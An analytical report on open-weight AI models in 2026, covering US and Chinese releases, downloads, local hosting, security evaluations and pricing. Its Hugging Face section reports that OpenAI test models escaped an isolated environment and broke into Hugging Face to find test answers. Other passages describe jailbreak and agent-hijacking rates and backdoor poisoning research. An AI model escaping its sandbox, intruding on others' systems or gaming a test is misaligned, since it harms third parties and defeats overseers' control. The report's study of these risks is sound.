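US open models have different license terms. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, and Epoch classes the weights of gpt-oss as unrestricted. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), anyone may modify Ergo and build it into commercial products for free, but only within Amazon's acceptable use policy. Open Source AI must allow use for any purpose, so Ergo would not qualify even if Amazon published everything else.

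Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, told an interviewer that Amazon had seen "a miss in the market" and that no American company of its reputation offered an open-weight model (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race*, 2026). This is hard to accept, since Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI had all released one. It would be fairer to say that no American company had published a very large one. Of the twelve models in Artificial Analysis's November comparison, seven were Chinese and three were American, and the American models had between 120 and 594 billion parameters.

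### Downloads and use

American open models trail Chinese ones most clearly in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion against 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. The report assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so these figures don't show where the people downloading the models are.

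A download in these figures is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files. If an automated test fetches a small model every time a programmer edits the code, each fetch counts, but a bank that copies a large model once and serves it to 50,000 employees counts as one download. Cloud companies that keep their own copies hardly appear in the figures. The count therefore favours small models, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of it. Alibaba publishes many of them. In February 2026, six of its small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and NVIDIA.

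Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, models that other people make by fine-tuning an existing one. Derivatives take some effort to produce, so they are better evidence that somebody found the original useful. However, spam distorted the figures for at least one month. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. American companies led in 2024, when developers built on Meta's Llama.

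The report's comparison with the newer American developers is a little unfair, because Lambert and Brand set the total for new American entrants against Qwen's total since 2023. NVIDIA, Ai2 and IBM together had some 54 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026. Qwen gained about 617 million over roughly the same months, which is still more than ten times as many.

But people adopt American models when a company offers the right one. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, which removes much of the advantage of being small or old. 180 days after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as its comparison model, while DeepSeek V3.2 never matched its own. By late May, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model with between 100 and 250 billion parameters.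 American developers seem to have lost ground mostly because they lacked competitive models, not because users preferred Chinese suppliers.

OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the models they choose, counts tokens instead of downloads. Forkast reports that Chinese models rose from under 2% of its tokens in late 2024 to more than half in June 2026. In the week to 3 December, Chinese models had 73% and American models 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

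Token counts are a better measure of actual use than downloads, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual. They tend to be people who want to switch between models, whereas a company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT can buy from the developer. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts the service's share of the world's tokens at only 1–2%, though the figure is rough. The venture capital firm a16z cites a study it did with OpenRouter as evidence that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, but OpenRouter's traffic is too small and unrepresentative to support a claim about all usage.

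OpenRouter also doesn't count the use of models that companies run themselves. Uren gives the example of Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a proprietary model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's customers may not know that they are using Chinese weights, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenRouter would record that use.

American models have a larger share of use when consumer products are included. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models had more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that use is of closed chat services, however, and American developers supply a minority of the open models that programmers and companies build on.

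### Why American companies held back

The best-supported explanation is financial. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and a customer who can download equivalent weights has less reason to pay. NVIDIA sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both can earn money when customers run a free model, and both have published large ones. This explanation is inferred from which companies release open models, not from their stated reasons, and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss does not fit it neatly. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst cited by UA.News, says open models may bring work to sellers of hardware and cloud services, but that lasting revenue from it remains uncertain.

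Chinese developers face different incentives. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot could spread the model through other companies' machines by publishing the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. An American company without such backing could not simply copy their approach.

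Mozilla's Krikorian argued that the heads of American laboratories would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition, as Axios reported in mid-July in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI and Google signed the technology companies' letter supporting open weights, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic did not sign, but it opposed a ban. Fear of competition may explain why companies keep their best weights private, but it does not show that they all wanted to suppress open models.

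Another reason is fear of distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that, The Next Web reported, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The House committee says major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. Reuters reported in November that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

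There is good evidence that American companies and agencies worry about distillation, but it is a weaker reason for keeping weights private than it sounds. Most of the models that Chinese companies are accused of copying were already closed. Publishing the weights would make copying easier, since the copier could fine-tune the original directly and run it without usage limits or the risk of an account ban. A developer therefore has a reason to withhold its newest model, but much less reason to withhold one that competitors have already matched.

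Regulatory uncertainty is the least convincing explanation so far. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary rules would chill open development. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had declined to impose the ban it debated over the summer, and Meta returned to open weights in August despite the uncertainty. The uncertainty may even have helped American developers. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on advanced AI, said customers wanted American open-weight models partly because they were unsure about regulation and continued access to foreign ones. Anews also reports that in November a congressional commission on China recommended restricting new uses of Chinese models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards. Such restrictions would also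 send some buyers to American suppliers.

Finally, developers complain that releases are too unpredictable to plan around. A company that spends months adapting its software to one family of models wants to know that a better version will follow. Meta's releases have been irregular. Its models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data in January 2025, but none by August, after Llama 4 had come out. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, but it published Muse Glimmer four months later. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, by comparison, has 66 models. However, Llama's use on OpenRouter collapsed as much stronger Chinese models appeared, so irregular releases cannot be the only cause. Llama and Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives through a year with few releases, which suggests that many developers will stay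 with a model they know.

### Whether leading with closed models is enough

A reader could accept all these figures and still think they don't matter, because American companies make the most capable models and earn most of the revenue, and a country doesn't need to lead in everything. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and warned, in a post that Krywko quotes, that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

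The day before OSI's post, Williams (2026) replied to the general view, though not to Ball, in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*. She argued that the American focus on frontier models could be losing out to a cheaper, open alternative. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives a reason. It divides the AI industry into energy, chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, and argues that applications created nearly all the value in the internet era. It predicts that most AI applications will use open models, because startups can adapt them into specialised systems that outperform general ones.

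That is a forecast, and OpenRouter's figures support it only for customers like OpenRouter's. For difficult scientific work, closed models are still far enough ahead to be the better choice. But a company that needs to hold the weights itself can't use a closed model, however good it is. Such a company can use Chinese open models for now, so whether the United States has too few of its own depends largely on whether the Chinese ones remain available.

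The House committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The committee's warnings about hidden security flaws are less specific, and Uren calls them "a bit handwavy". Export restrictions would not disable copies that people had already downloaded, but those copies would fall further behind newer models every few months. By Amazon's figures, a firm that had to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo in December would have lost little performance on coding but considerably more on scientific work.

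## What running a model on one's own computers gives its user

In her September post, Steen-James credits open models with "local control" but doesn't explain the phrase. In practice it means the user decides which model runs, on which machines, with what changes and for how long. How much control a user has depends on the model's size and on what the user can install and maintain.

### From download to working service

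The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers to evaluate it in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and chose a numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds each weight more coarsely, which can make the outputs worse. CAISI chose an 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. The staff reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that neither the rounding nor a setup mistake had damaged the model.

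The user runs the model with an inference program such as vLLM, which is open source. The program loads the weights into memory, takes requests from the organisation's other software and returns the outputs. The user can also fine-tune the model on examples to change its behaviour. Changing every weight takes several times as much memory as inference, so many people leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. To keep a version, the user saves the weights and the software that runs them.

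All of this also works on rented machines. The cloud company keeps the hardware, but the user still chooses the version and the settings. A host, which runs the model for its customers, makes those choices for them. It might store the weights at a lower precision or filter the outputs, and customers might not notice. CAISI avoided both Z.ai's API and the hosts, and warned that tests through them could give different results.

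### How much memory a model needs

A short sum gives the memory that the weights take up:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8, or 4 billion bytes, which is 4 GB. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB. The same sum for some of the American models gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Machine that could hold it at 4 bits |
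|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | Laptop with 32 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 1.2 TB | 297 GB | Two GPUs of a current eight-GPU server |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | Four GPUs of the same server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | The whole server |

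The real files are somewhat larger because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), measured Kimi K3's files at 1,560.94 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory, which the model has to share with other programs. The server in the table is a DGX B300, whose eight GPUs have 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB in total, according to NVIDIA. It weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW, so it belongs in a data centre. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one of these servers, because the GPUs also need room for the text they are processing. The previous generation of NVIDIA chips has less memory, and a user needs at least 16 of them. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot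 as recommending 64 or more. Hyperstack got the model working on 32 older GPUs, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This saves much calculation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so the machine has to keep them all in memory.

Full local control is common only for small and medium-sized models. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that Hugging Face has two million open models and that many run on a laptop. The models that run on a laptop don't come close to the best closed models, however. A hospital with a single data-centre GPU could run gpt-oss-120b, but running Kimi K3 requires buying or renting a large server and employing people to maintain it. Everyone else has to use Kimi K3 through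 a hosting company, which lets them choose a supplier but doesn't give them control of the model.

### What the user controls

A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. A closed provider can promise in a contract not to train on a customer's data, to delete it after a set time and to store it in a particular country. The customer still has to hand the data over and trust the provider to keep those promises and keep intruders out. Many firms already trust an email provider in the same way, so keeping data in-house matters most to organisations that can't send it out for legal or secrecy reasons. Local hosting doesn't guarantee that data stays private if the model can use the internet, because an attacker may trick it into sending files out.

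Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or change it without the user's knowledge. A closed model can disappear quickly, as American customers learned in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig linked the order to a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Hugging Face tried Fable 5 in mid-July, so the interruption lasted about a month at most.

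A closed provider can offer in a contract to keep a version available until a certain date, give notice before retiring it and pay compensation if it breaks either promise, but it can't promise to defy a government. Still, customers can protect themselves more cheaply than by running their own server. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and another law firm, Steptoe, advised clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Krikorian suggests keeping an open model ready even while relying mainly on a closed one. Local weights also protect users better against a supplier than against their own government. If the US government banned a Chinese model, copies of it would still run, but a US hospital would have to stop using them to comply with the law.

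A user with local weights can also adapt the model in any way they have the skill for, including removing its refusals. A closed provider may sell fine-tuning, but it decides which methods to allow, and the customer cannot take the resulting model elsewhere. Krikorian thinks this matters less than it used to, because much of what a product does now depends on the software around the model, which determines what the model can reach, remember and act on. A firm could own its weights and still find it expensive to leave the company that supplies that software.

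Finally, the user can inspect the model. Anyone with the weights can run as many tests as they like and record the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A closed provider can give some of this access to testers it selects. CAISI, for example, ran its capability tests on versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't get. But a model's billions of weights can't be read like a program's source code, and they don't show what data the model was trained on.

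### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known example of these advantages comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. In July 2026, its staff found that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own to carry out tasks, had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the staff found no sign that it had tampered with the public models. They wanted to use an AI model to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

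The company's staff first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, one of these models was Fable 5. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what they say would usually have taken days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

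Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been a combination of its own models. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test how well they could attack computer systems. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Accounts differ on what GLM-5.2 contributed. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company had used it to contain the attack, and Mint's headline goes further. The company's written account mentions the model only when describing the log analysis. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) likewise describes its use in a forensic review after the security team had contained the intrusion. The company's written account is more detailed and probably more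 reliable.

The developer Simon Willison thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. The episode is good evidence that a closed provider's rules can block legitimate work at a critical time, and that a capable in-house model solves the problem. But it doesn't show that open models are better at security work. CAISI had just tested GLM-5.2 on building attacks from known software flaws, and it scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

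GLM-5.2 may have been useful because of how Z.ai trained it as well as because its weights were public. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. An open-weight model with stricter refusals might also have refused to process the log until someone modified it. Closed providers can also loosen their rules for people they have vetted. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders. A company that had joined before an attack might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would still have had to send the log to OpenAI.

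Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a model vetted and ready before an attack, which is easier for a company that already has the servers and the specialists. The incident is mixed evidence for the need for more American open models. The Chinese model that Hugging Face chose did the job, but a broad ban on Chinese models would have ruled it out.

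### What the user has to take on

Running a large model takes skilled staff. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, vLLM's developers could offer their software for running it only as a ready-made package, because the software depended on a complicated set of other programs, some of them unfinished. It also needs a recent NVIDIA driver, according to vLLM's installation page, *Kimi K3*, so some users would have to upgrade their servers first. Google Cloud, which sells a solution, calls serving a model of this size "an operational challenge". Small models are much easier to run, and free programs can install one on a laptop in a few minutes.

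The user also becomes responsible for security, including installing fixes for flaws in the inference software. Downloading a model is risky too. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes a fake copy of an OpenAI open-weight model on Hugging Face that came with a program for stealing passwords and other data. SkillSafe sells protection against such attacks, but even a genuine model carries some risk. vLLM's standard command for starting Kimi K3 allows code supplied with the model to run on the server, so the user is trusting Moonshot's code as well as its weights.

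Someone who keeps a fixed version of a model also keeps its weaknesses until they fine-tune them away or install a newer model. If the developer of a closed model discovers that outsiders can easily trick it, the developer can retrain the model and replace it for every customer at once.

The user also still depends on other companies. vLLM supports Kimi K3 on chips from NVIDIA and AMD, so a firm that leaves a closed developer still relies on one of two chip makers, or on a cloud company that buys from them. Using a host also raises licensing and testing issues. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The article also quotes documentation in which Microsoft says it has not evaluated the models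 it offers but doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese ones, and leaves the testing to the customer.

### Behaviour that comes with the weights

A user who downloads a model also gets the tendencies that its developer trained into it, deliberately or not. This is the main reason people give for caring where an open model comes from. Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps data from going to China, but it doesn't change how the model responds.

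CAISI produced the most widely quoted evidence in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three main differences from American models:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to be susceptible to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and the agent follows them.
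- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Hijacking should worry a business most, because it makes the company's own agent act against it. Jailbreaks matter more to companies that offer a model to the public than to those whose only users are their staff. The political bias remains after a download because, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* observes, it is in the weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's service.

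These results do not show that open weights are less secure. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that in the same tests OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The results also don't apply to all Chinese models. When CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 the following July, none worked. In a harder test that used attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Just Security's article argues that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a sensible safety standard. That is hard to accept for hijacking, though GLM-5.2 did answer sensitive biological questions more often than the American models.

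The political bias also varies by language. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A news service working in Chinese would encounter the bias, but an American company using the model to write code in English might never see it.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* gives a rate of 27.2% for code meant for an industrial control system in Tibet. If that case showed the full 50% relative increase, the normal rate was about 18%.

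CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek did this on purpose. Lawfare reports that it suspects training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this affected unrelated work. In comments published by SecurityBrief UK, the researchers stressed that the effect was an average and said that other companies' models might have similar triggers. Determining how unusual DeepSeek-R1 was would require running the same test on many models from several countries.

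Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, ran a similar test in 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. Its *What's in America's Code?* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told they were working for a US federal agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for one of them, which the Manhattan Institute identifies as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and by 20% and 5% for the other two. The score for the fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, did not change. The testers found no backdoors, meaning hidden ways in.

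The 130% increase deserves a follow-up, but the study can't support a general conclusion about Chinese models. An increase of 5% could easily be chance. Because models refused so many requests, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. Claude was the only American model tested, so Booz Allen couldn't separate the effect of nationality from the ordinary differences between developers. Its technical appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. According to the text, the Chinese models refused every task directed against China and accepted the equivalent task against Russia, but no average refusal rate in the accompanying chart is above 80%.

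The most serious fear is that the model itself contains a backdoor and will behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant one. It says there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model. But it adds that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that users have no reliable way to check for backdoors. This is a reasonable argument for keeping such models out of a power station's control system, but a much weaker one for stopping a shop from using them to write product descriptions.

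After OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in October that companies should prefer Western models for cybersecurity, Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an expert who said that deployment, data isolation and access permissions matter more than a model's origin. The newspaper also said that competition from Chinese models was putting OpenAI under growing pressure. Both sides have an obvious interest in the dispute. The advice about permissions is sound for any model, since an agent can't leak payroll data it has no access to. But isolating a model doesn't protect a company from flawed code that the model writes and the company installs elsewhere, so the code needs testing too.

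### Sovereignty

Some supporters of open models apply the argument about control to whole countries. They argue that a government or national industry should be able to use AI without permission from a foreign company or state. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, which would sell many of the chips these countries would use, wrote in July that open models "enable sovereignty", and the companies' letter that he was promoting contains the phrase "sovereign use of AI".

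The June order gave foreign governments a good reason to take this seriously, because it excluded people by nationality. A European ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost the service because of a decision made in Washington, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented that. A service built on downloaded weights would have kept running, whether the weights were American or Chinese.

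For the United States, the sovereignty argument depends more on where the weights come from. American agencies are not at risk of a foreign government cutting off their access to American closed models, so the argument gives them a reason to want American open models only for work that they must do on their own machines and would not trust to Chinese weights. The evidence on hijacking and flawed code supports some caution about Chinese weights, mainly in government and critical infrastructure.

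Even a country with its own copy of the weights still depends partly on others. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 has to wait for Moonshot to publish the next version, and it has to buy chips for its servers from American companies, whose exports the US government can also restrict.

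## How open models affect prices and competition

Steen-James expects lower costs to promote competition. The usual argument is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, many hosts can sell the same model, and they undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of the computing. Buyers would then move to the cheapest option, and developers of closed models would have to lower their prices or lose customers. Economists have good data on hosts and their prices, but much less on how developers of closed models respond.

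### From published weights to lower prices

Most of the data come from OpenRouter, because it publishes the price and use of every model it offers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 companies selling inference there in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers served open models. Fourteen open models had ten or more hosts, but 137 had only one, so publishing a model's weights allows hosts to compete but doesn't guarantee that they will. Several clouds may also sell the same closed model, but they don't compete on price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that all five sellers of Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price.

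Open models are cheaper. In the summer of 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, according to Nagle and Yue. Part of that gap could be because people use weaker models for easier work. But when Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, the open ones still cost about 87% less.

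It is harder to show that rivalry between hosts causes the difference. Nagle and Yue think rivalry is the main cause, and they found that open models with more hosts tend to cost less. However, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only -0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. Demirer and colleagues also found that hosts of identical weights charge very different prices, partly because faster hosts can charge more. Some open models may be cheap because they need less computing, or because their developers want to attract users.

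On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first such rise for an open model. DeepSeek's customers should leave if other hosts can serve the same weights at the old price. Otherwise, the old price was probably below the cost of running the model.

### Whether buyers switch and closed developers respond

Many buyers don't shop around. Demirer and colleagues also had company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to mid-2025, which showed that in any given month at least half of the companies used a single model, and most of the others used one model for more than 90% of their work. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, lists some reasons: teams have tuned their software to how one model behaves, they trust a familiar supplier, or they want contractual assurances that nobody offers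 with an open model. Some buyers can't use the cheapest models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports, without giving names, that several organisations had ruled out Qwen for branding or compliance reasons.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much this reluctance costs customers. For each closed model, they looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark, then calculated the saving if every customer switched. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price. They put the saving across the whole market at $24.8 billion for 2025, a figure that Mozilla has repeated. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that benchmark scores fully measure usefulness and that switching is free, and it extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of the market.

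They also did the reverse calculation, which has received less attention. If open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more. Cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite would absorb much of the demand. Neither calculation includes any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones, which is the effect Steen-James's argument most depends on.

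The direct evidence of that pressure is weak. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers usually keep a model at its launch price for as long as they sell it, and release its successor at a similar price. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open ones in 10.5%. Customers of closed developers benefit instead from better models at the old price, or from smaller, cheaper ones.

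OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its index of prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The lowest price for GPT-4's level of performance fell much further, about sixtyfold in 45 months by Mozilla's count. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Mozilla attributes much of the decline to open models, because prices dropped sharply within months of the releases of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024. The timing is consistent with this, but closed developers were also competing with one another, and nobody has separated the two effects.

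More recent figures come from Vercel, which runs websites for software developers and sells access to models through a gateway similar to OpenRouter. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that the share of tokens going to open-weight models there rose from 13% in April 2026 to 56% in August. So these customers do switch models quickly. Yet Anthropic received at least 61% of the spending in every month from December to August. Nine out of ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, but more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. Anthropic kept its customers by offering them a cheaper model. Competition from open models may have pushed it to do so, though competition from OpenAI and Google was reason enough.

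### What comparable models cost

Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) compared prices in August using Artificial Analysis's index, on the scale then in use. It also estimated the cost of each model's output for one of the index's tasks, since some models write far more than others to reach an answer.

| Model | Weights | Score | Price per million output tokens | Output cost per task |
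|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 61 | $25.00 | $0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $50.00 | $1.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $30.00 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $15.00 | $0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $4.40 | $0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 50 | $0.28 | $0.02 |

Kimi K3 costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only 7% less per task, because it uses nearly twice as many tokens. Models that score a few points lower are much cheaper. GLM-5.2 costs about a quarter as much per task as Sol, and DeepSeek V4 Flash about a thirty-fifth. Even if DeepSeek's price rise applied in full to V4 Flash, a task would cost about ten cents.

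These rough numbers come from a personal website, which had to infer the number of tasks for most of the models. They also leave out the cost of input. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Artificial Analysis put the full cost of a task with Fable 5 at $3.14, about twice the estimate in the table. Its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $3.69 per task because it reasoned at greater length, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75%. Anyone comparing suppliers should therefore run their own tasks on each model and compare the bills.

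Kimi K3's high price may be partly due to its licence. Larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot can limit how far they undercut it. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, so any host can sell it. The argument that rival hosts push prices down therefore applies least to Kimi K3, the strongest open model in the table.

### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Krikorian wrote in July that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" but receive about 4% of the money. Both numbers come from Mozilla's report, but they cover different periods. The 4% is Nagle and Yue's average for OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of the tokens. The one-third figure is open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, as Shrivastava explains. Comparing the later share of tokens with the earlier share of revenue makes the imbalance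 look worse than it was.

Neither number represents the whole market. MIT Sloan quotes Nagle as saying that OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to use open models. The data also leave out chat subscriptions, which bring in a lot of money for closed developers, and open models that companies run for themselves. Estimates differ even for OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue never found more than 30% of tokens going to open models in the summer of 2025. Demirer and colleagues report that the share reached 45% that August, but elsewhere in the same paper they say it was consistently below 30%.

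Nagle and Yue also estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged for it. This method leaves out discounts and understates what more expensive hosts earned. The estimate is of what customers paid to whoever ran the model. When an independent host serves DeepSeek's weights, the money goes to the host, and DeepSeek may get nothing. The developers' share of revenue from open models was therefore probably below 4%.

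The figure for open models' share of work is also out of date. Tunguz, a venture investor, put open-weight models at 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify in June 2026. On Vercel's gateway in August, they had 56% of the tokens and 14% of the spending. That share of spending is much larger than the 4% in Nagle and Yue's data, but Vercel's customers still paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models, compared with about six times in the earlier data.

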